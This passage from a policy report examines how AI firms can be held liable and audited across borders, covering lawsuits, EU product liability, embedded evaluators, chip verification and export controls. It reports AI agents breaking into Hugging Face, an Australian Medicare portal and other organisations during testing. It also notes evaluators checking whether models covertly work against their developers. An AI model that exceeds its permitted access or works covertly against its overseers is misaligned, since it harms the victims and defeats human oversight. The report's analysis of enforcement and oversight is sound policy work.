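All these disputes concern harm that a claimant says has already happened, but Florida is making a rarer request, for a court to restrict future development. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on September 28 he asked a court to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that he filed the request in a state court in Highlands County. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published about a month later, mentions no ruling.

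If the judge agreed, the order could come much faster than damages, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court by ignoring it. But it would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek could carry on. A county judge would also have to decide what counts as adequate safety for a technology that few outsiders can test. OpenAI would probably argue that Florida has no authority to control research in California.

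### One claim from injury to payment

Suppose the attack on the hospital in country C, described in the first section, also injures a patient. This time the firm trained the model in A, where it has its headquarters, and runs it on servers in B. The patient has no contract with the firm. Her claim has to pass six stages, and the firm can fight it at each one. If she had an 80% chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, she would have about a 26% chance of being paid.

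A court in C needs **personal jurisdiction**, meaning authority over the firm. Courts in many countries accept a claim if the damage happened in their country. American courts also require the defendant to have deliberately dealt with the place where it is sued. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey for a hand injury because the company had not targeted that state. If C has a similar rule, a firm that sells subscriptions in C will probably have to defend itself there, but a firm whose agent escaped from a test could argue that it never dealt with C.

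Legislatures can sometimes widen courts' authority over foreign defendants. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets American victims of terrorism sue Palestinian organisations in federal court over attacks abroad. It held that the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less strictly than that of state courts. Congress might therefore be able to let Americans harmed by foreign AI developers sue them in federal court.

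**Dismissal in favour of another forum.** The patient could sue in A instead, whose courts have jurisdiction because the firm is based there. But an American judge can dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear, a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal of claims against American manufacturers over a plane crash in Scotland, although Scottish law was less favourable to the victims' families. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, American courts dismissed the victims' claims against Union Carbide in favour of India's courts, and the company settled there for $470 million.

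A dismissal does not always end the claim, because the judge can require the firm to accept the jurisdiction of C's courts. But dismissal causes delay, and some claimants give up. EU courts generally may not dismiss a suit against an EU-based company on this ground. English courts have also become more willing to hear claims about harm abroad. In November 2025, the High Court found the mining company BHP liable for a dam collapse in Brazil, ten years after the disaster and before any trial on damages.

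**Choice of law.** The court must then decide whose law applies. EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, with special rules for defective products. American courts often weigh each country's connections to the case. The claim could fail at this step if C's law imposes strict liability but the judge applies A's law, which requires proof of carelessness.

The patient may have no claim under an American statute. US courts presume that federal statutes apply only to conduct inside the country unless they clearly indicate otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought shares abroad could not sue under the main US securities fraud provision, even though the alleged deception involved a Florida subsidiary. The Court looked at where the shares were bought because the provision focuses on the transaction rather than the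 deception.

Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad and, if not, whether the conduct it focuses on took place in the United States. The Court also treated the right to sue separately from the prohibition, finding that a US racketeering law covers some foreign crimes but that private plaintiffs must prove an injury to their business or property in the United States. The US anti-hacking law expressly covers some foreign computers, but after *RJR* a court might still ask whether a person injured in C can sue under it. The patient would also have to prove intentional access, which is difficult if nobody at the firm knew what the agent was doing.

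The presumption doesn't apply to an ordinary negligence claim, because that claim rests on judge-made law. The patient's lawyers would probably rely on negligence.

**Evidence held abroad.** A patient suing an AI firm in one country may need training records held in a second country and logs held in a third. The court hearing her case can ask for them under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention if the countries have joined it, but many members refuse requests for documents before trial. If the training records are in the United States, the patient can ask a federal court there to order the firm to produce evidence for her case abroad. If the records are in China, the firm needs government approval before giving them to a foreign court. The firm may also have deleted the logs.

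To win a judgment, the patient must still show that the model caused her injury. The firm can blame the hospital's poor security, or a user in a fourth country who gave the agent its instructions. Her case is easier if country C's law presumes part of what she would otherwise have to prove.

**Collection.** If the firm has no assets in C, the patient must ask the courts in A to enforce the judgment. In the United States, state law governs enforcement, and most states will enforce a foreign money judgment if the original court had jurisdiction and the procedure was fair. The firm can contest both points again in the enforcing court. Chevron never paid a $9.5 billion Ecuadorian pollution judgment because it had almost no assets in Ecuador, an American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, and Canadian courts refused to let the plaintiffs collect from a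 subsidiary.

### Two ways to make a decision count abroad

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make it easier to enforce judgments abroad. A member's courts must enforce another member's judgment without retrying the case if the judgment meets the convention's conditions. The parties are Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and the EU (except Denmark), according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are not parties. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

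The convention might not help the patient even if A joined. One of its conditions for injury claims is that the act directly causing the harm happened in the country that gave the judgment. The firm would argue that it trained and ran the model elsewhere, while the patient would argue that the agent acted in C. She could avoid this dispute if the firm had a branch in C responsible for the activity or had defended the case there without contesting jurisdiction. The convention also excludes privacy, defamation, intellectual property and certain competition claims, as the law firm Stephens Scown notes, and courts may refuse to enforce punitive damages.

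The New York Convention of 1958 covers awards by arbitrators, who are private judges that the sides in a dispute have agreed to obey. *Contracting States*, a list on the convention's website, shows 172 parties. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, includes China in its list, and the United States has belonged since 1970.

| | Hague Judgments Convention | New York Convention |
|---|---|---|
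| **What courts must enforce** | Civil judgments from other members' courts | Arbitrators' awards |
| **United States and China** | Neither is bound | Both are bound |
| **Must the defendant have agreed in advance?** | No | Yes |
| **Main reasons for refusal** | Fraud, lack of notice, public policy | No valid agreement, unfair procedure, public policy |

Arbitration therefore suits a contract between AI firms in different countries. If an American and a Chinese developer signed a conditional pledge with deposits, an arbitrator in Singapore could decide whether one had cheated, and courts in both countries would normally have to enforce the award. The firms could choose an arbitrator who understands model evaluations and keep their trade secrets out of open court. Arbitration can also be quick, since under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules an emergency arbitrator normally issues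 a provisional order within 15 days of receiving the file.

Firms cannot use arbitration to avoid competition law, because a court can refuse to enforce an award that upholds an illegal cartel. Arbitration's secrecy, which attracts firms, may also hide a dangerous breach from regulators and the public. The injured patient never agreed to arbitrate, so she can't start a case, and an award between two firms would normally give her nothing. If the firms promised in advance to arbitrate with anyone their models injure, she could win an award enforceable almost anywhere. Firms have little reason to promise this unless a law or an insurer requires it.

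### Europe's new product liability rules

If C is an EU country, the revised Product Liability Directive would help the patient at several of these stages. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it now counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, according to the corrected text of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

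If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The definition of a representative seems broad enough to include the one that foreign model providers must appoint under the AI Act. She would then have a defendant in the EU, though it might not be able to pay large damages.

The directive also reduces the problem of getting evidence from abroad. Once the patient shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. The court doesn't need to send anyone to A or B, because the firm harms its own case by withholding the records. The court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult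 to prove.

But several limits matter for frontier AI:

- Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data used exclusively for work. The patient could sue, but the hospital could not sue for its ruined computers, nor could a company like Hugging Face.
- A manufacturer escapes liability if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service in the EU. An agent that broke out of an internal test in California would probably fall outside the directive.
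- A manufacturer can argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. For frontier models, whose makers often discover new behaviour after release, this could be a powerful defence.

Countries can remove the scientific knowledge defence in some circumstances, and Finland's draft law omits it, while Germany and several others are keeping it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, updated August 2026). Finland and Sweden also want to drop the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty (Faegre Drinker, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The same model could therefore be riskier to sell in Finland than in Germany.

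Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and some are late. Only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by August, according to Freeman and colleagues. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by December 4. A victim generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline she may have to use the old rules or seek compensation from the state.

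In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument over AI liability. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims, and the product liability directive largely leaves out harm from models that nobody sells. The second gap matters more for a race between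 developers, and a law that covered testing would fill it.

Italy has acted alone on AI liability. Since September 30, 2026, anyone harmed by an AI system there can use new disclosure rules and a presumption of causation, and can sue the responsible party's liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

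### Claims between states

The patient's government could also raise the matter with A's government. International law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other countries, though it does not make the state responsible for everything its companies do. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to compensate the United States for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter had done to farms in Washington State. The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter, so a claim between states can change how a firm operates.

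The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, applied this duty to climate change in a July 2025 opinion. It found that states must use "due diligence" to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. A state may therefore break international law by failing to limit its companies' emissions. The judges also found that a state can be held responsible even though many states contribute to the damage.

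A similar argument for AI would be that a government hosting frontier firms must assess the danger, set rules and check that the firms obey them. The standard would rise as the evidence of danger grew, and it would be higher for the United States than for a poor country with one data centre. A government that knew its firms' AI agents had attacked foreign computers and did nothing would have a weak defence.

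The analogy is limited because the climate opinion relied on decades of environmental treaties and on a scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus on AI risk. States also disagree about whether they have a binding duty to prevent cyberattacks from their territory, and UN reports describe preventing them as a voluntary norm. Even if the duty applies, a state that regulates carefully hasn't broken it just because an accident happens.

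A government also needs a court that can hear its claim. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given any. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government systems in 2026, but Australia could not take the United States to the ICJ over this unless a treaty covered the dispute or the United States agreed. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI without a treaty or US consent, but the opinion would not be binding, and the court's opinion on climate change took more than two years.

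State immunity also generally prevents domestic courts from hearing claims against foreign governments, with exceptions for commercial activity and some injuries. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a claim by an American whose home computer had allegedly been infected with Ethiopian government spyware. The court held that the injury exception applied only if the entire wrong occurred in the United States, and part of the hacking had taken place abroad. A private firm such as OpenAI does not have this immunity, but a developer majority-owned by its government might.

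## Finding out whether a firm has broken a rule

Courts and regulators can punish only the breaches they know about. In the repeated game, a fine of 5 deterred cheating if the authority detected at least one breach in three. Whether an authority can detect that many depends on the rule, because some breaches leave almost no trace outside the firm.

| What the enforcer wants to know | Traces outside the firm | How a firm could hide it |
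|---|---|---|
| Did it start a large training run? | Electricity use, waste heat, chip purchases | Split the run between sites |
| What did it use its computing power for? | Cloud bills | Mislabel jobs in its own logs |
| How much did it spend on safety? | Job adverts, published research | Count ordinary product testing as safety work |
| Is it using an unreleased model internally? | Almost none | Say nothing |
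| Have its models broken into other systems? | The victims' logs | Say nothing, and hope nobody traces the attack |

Large training runs are the hardest activity for a firm to hide, and internal use of its models is the easiest. Amodei's proposed waiting period restricts internal use, so violations would be hard to detect.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and made it public on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

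In June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations, and Anadolu Agency reported that the disclosure covered tests going back to April.

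As far as public accounts show, no regulator or auditor discovered any of these incidents. These are only the incidents that became public, so they probably make detection look better than it is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, a number no court has tested yet.

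The usual outside testing would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that evaluators have mostly received the final version of a model shortly before its release, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it gains if firms let evaluators in earlier, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

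### Reports from the firm itself

The cheapest source of information is the firm itself, which pays for its own monitoring and can read its own logs wherever they are. California and the EU already require incident reports. Illinois will require them from January 2027, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting such incidents to each other.

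If the Medicare access had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by one to five weeks. It would not have shortened the month or more between the access and OpenAI's discovery of it, because the 72 hours start when the firm learns of the incident. Such a deadline also gives a firm some reason to look less carefully for incidents, so a reporting duty needs to come with a monitoring duty.

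A firm that knows it has broken a rule will report itself only if staying silent would cost more. In the AI Act example, a silent firm has a 20% chance of paying a $1.2 billion fine, so silence costs it $240 million on average. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can charge firms that confess slightly less than this expected cost, here perhaps $230 million, and deter breaches almost as well while saving itself an investigation. But if the chance of discovery is 1%, the authority can charge only about $12 million before silence becomes cheaper. Self-reporting therefore works badly unless the authority has some other way of discovering breaches.

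This is hardest for a regulator abroad, which can demand a report as a condition of sale but can't easily check it.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance.

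According to Cooley (2026), this duty has the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act also requires developers to plan for risks from their internal use of models, so an auditor can examine the activity that leaves the fewest traces outside the firm. But the developer writes the safety framework, and an auditor has little ground to fail a firm for following a lax one. Audits are also annual, so there would be one or two during Gan's 18-month takeoff, and a breach just after the first could go unnoticed for a year.

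Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reports that only the attorney general can seek them. A thorough audit might cost more than the penalty for skipping it, but everybody would notice that the report was missing.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two audit bills in autumn 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI models, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to certify them. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California will have this register before it requires firms to hire an auditor. The register could still help firms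 in Illinois, which will need to find qualified auditors by 2028, and the Accord's signatories, which have promised to hire auditors sooner.

A private auditor can often check records held abroad more easily than a government inspector can, because the developer can give its auditor a login to a data centre in another country, while an inspector usually needs that country's permission to go there. Local law may still forbid the records from leaving the country. Developers below the revenue threshold don't need an auditor.

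### Evaluators inside the firm

An evaluator who works in the firm's offices all year could notice a breach when it happens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Amodei's pledge to admit such evaluators, and to give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone further so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing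 the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR had to bargain for these terms. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

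On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

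Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

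An assessor who studies one training run can't discover that the firm broke a rule in another. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A one-off audit on the original schedule would have missed the additional transcripts.

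Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to prove or disprove. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that the company's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a claim this precise turned out to be false, an enforcer could also use it to support a deception case.

All this access depends on the firm's consent, which it can withdraw. An embedded team also cannot check a developer that never invites one.

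### Who pays the auditor

METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk annoying a developer. Its Hugging Face inquiry nevertheless used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, and ran on a model from the same family as the attackers. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups, states that evaluators should have no other significant business with the firms they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that condition.

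The Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, has its own independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Under it, an evaluator could be considering a job offer from the firm under review or hoping to be invited to the next review, and the evaluator's donors could own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such conflicts give evaluators reasons to be gentle, but they don't show that any evaluator has been. But METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

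Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to companies they audit, and made an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company that had hired a member of its audit team into a top finance job. Congress also created a public board to inspect auditors, but no such board inspects AI evaluators.

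When Andersen itself collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. In 2023, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. That rate is roughly the minimum in the repeated game with a fine, and it comes from an industry with a century of practice and agreed accounting rules.

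The best evidence on how to improve auditing comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this by charging frontier firms a levy and assigning the auditors itself, though only a handful of organisations can do the work.

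### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal breaches that firms leave out of their reports and hide from their auditors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often get rewards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41%.

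Illinois will require developers to provide confidential reporting channels and protect employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Such laws are useful only if employees trust them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

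If employees are afraid to report breaches, that fear also makes audits less effective. Suppose auditors detect 20% of breaches and employees independently reveal 20%. Together they expose 36%, just over the one in three needed for the fine to deter breaches. But if auditors learn most of what they know from employees, a firm that frightens its staff reduces both figures.

Whistleblowing is much more dangerous across a border. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays rewards to informants who live abroad, but in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014) an American appeals court held that the law's protection against retaliation did not cover a man in Taiwan who had worked for Siemens in China. A Chinese engineer who told the American government about a secret training run could face prosecution at home. Employees also can't report what they never noticed, such as the Medicare access before August,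 and they may notice less as AI systems do more of the research.

### Checking chips and training runs

A firm's chips are easier to check than its intentions. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold in about three days and the American states' higher one in about 29. With cooling, it might draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building, the grid operator knows how much power it uses, and a cloud company knows which customer rented the chips.

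An outside observer cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing, because a centre that trains a model looks much like one that serves customers. Even rough internal logs may not distinguish the two, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check:

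1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on, in a form the owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show that their fingerprints match the declared runs. The inspectors repeat small parts of the training to confirm it.
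4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that inspectors know which ones exist.

The sample can be small. If a secret run uses 10,000 of the 100,000 chips, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it uses only 1,000, inspectors need to check about 300 for a 95% chance, but a run that small would take more than nine months to reach even the EU's lower threshold. Sampling cannot detect a run in an undeclared data centre, because its chips are never in the sample.

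Researchers have demonstrated parts of this on a small scale. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested methods for checking a training record on small language models and caught every type of forgery then in the literature. In 2024, another team showed that a developer can prove mathematically that it trained a network as claimed without revealing the network or the data. Proving each training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while some current models have a trillion.

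Nobody has publicly shown that any of this works on a frontier training run against a developer that is trying to cheat, let alone one with a government's help. The chips would need tamper-proof memory to store the fingerprints. Repeating a calculation on different chips also gives slightly different results, which could allow forgery. A limit on computing power restrains progress less each year as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Even a perfect check of the chips would not show how much a firm spent on safety or whether its safeguards worked.

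### Trade secrets and national security

Firms have good reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator may later work for a rival. Reuters reports that the labs discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic already keeps METR's embedded team separate, so that METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work.

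Evaluators can also lose secrets to thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several frontier firms would attract more capable attackers.

Most of these concerns about secrecy justify examining the material on the firm's own premises, not keeping evaluators out. A firm can let them read its training code without letting them copy it. Secrecy is harder to protect when the secret is itself the evidence. An evaluator who finds that a new training method makes a model deceptive can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could receive the full report while the public reads a redacted version, which is roughly what Illinois provides for.

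### Accepting another country's audit

A firm that sells in twenty countries would rather have one audit than twenty, and there are too few evaluators to do twenty. The EU's AI Office could use the evidence from an Illinois audit, such as test results and logs, but it would have to judge for itself whether that evidence satisfies European law, because the auditor checks compliance with Illinois law and the firm's own framework. To make this possible, the audit contract would have to let the auditor share its working papers with foreign regulators.

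Accepting another country's verdict takes much more trust. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019, after each side had assessed the other's inspectors.

Governments can also block an ally's checks on AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, when the *Telegraph* reported the change (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). A country that relies on another's goodwill for access can lose that access even if no firm breaks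 a promise.

China's dispute with American audit inspectors shows that threatening companies' access to investors can overcome a secrecy objection. For more than a decade, China did not give the American audit board full access to the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares, and by December 2022 the board said it had complete access. Evidence that such access is worth having comes from Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), who found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported more problems at their clients than those whose governments kept it out. But Congress could threaten the Chinese companies because they wanted American investors' money. It can't threaten a Chinese AI developer in the same way if the developer raises its money in Hong Kong and gives its models away.

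## Export controls on chips and models

A Chinese developer that raises no money in America and sells nothing there still needs chips. American companies design the best AI chips, and the factories that make them use American technology. The US government can control that supply to put pressure on firms that have not accepted its rules and own nothing an American court could seize.

### How the American system works

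The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology. It reviews some applications case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, meaning it normally refuses them. Any of four things can make a licence necessary for advanced AI chips.

| Reason for the licence | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the chip is going | An Nvidia H200 for a buyer in China |
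| Where the buyer has its headquarters | The same chip for a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country |
| Who the buyer is | Almost any American technology for a company on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist |
| What the buyer will do with it | Chips for a data centre abroad that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American licensing to goods made abroad with certain American technology. American police can't arrest a trader in Malaysia who ignores the rule, but BIS can put the trader's company on the Entity List and cut it off from American suppliers.

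Suppliers can still export to a listed company if they get a licence. The US Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, but it approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Most of these licences covered non-sensitive goods, and exporters use only about half of the licences they receive.

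BIS agents can inspect a buyer abroad only if the host government agrees, so sellers do most of the checking. A seller breaks the law if it knows that a chip is going to a forbidden user, and "knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. Individuals who wilfully break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The chips approved for China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chips, which are one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for sellers that meet certain conditions. Sales to China must not delay American orders or exceed half of the product's American sales. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American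 laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

In November, a House committee published the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent's chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 19 days at the chip speed assumed earlier for the EU's threshold.

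But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The records are therefore evidence of what the government was willing to let companies sell, but weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese developers gained.

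### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a large customer of Nvidia. American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police, according to a government statement summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

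Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon and the State Department had wanted the listing for months. The listing came less than four weeks after the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the accusation groundless. Commerce had not listed any company since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

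In this case the government had suspicions early and spent most of the time deciding whether to act on them, so better detection would not have helped much. A firm considering whether to smuggle chips will weigh both how often Commerce detects smuggling and how seldom it punishes anyone for it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Commerce's listing of Megaspeed would hardly affect the company's access to Nvidia chips, because it left out a footnote that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On that reading, which BIS shares, the omission matters only for weaker processors and other equipment.

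Export rules don't remove the chips that Megaspeed already has. Malaysia can do more about those chips. Its trade ministry said it would advise data centres in the country not to serve the seven companies that Commerce had listed.

### Renting instead of buying

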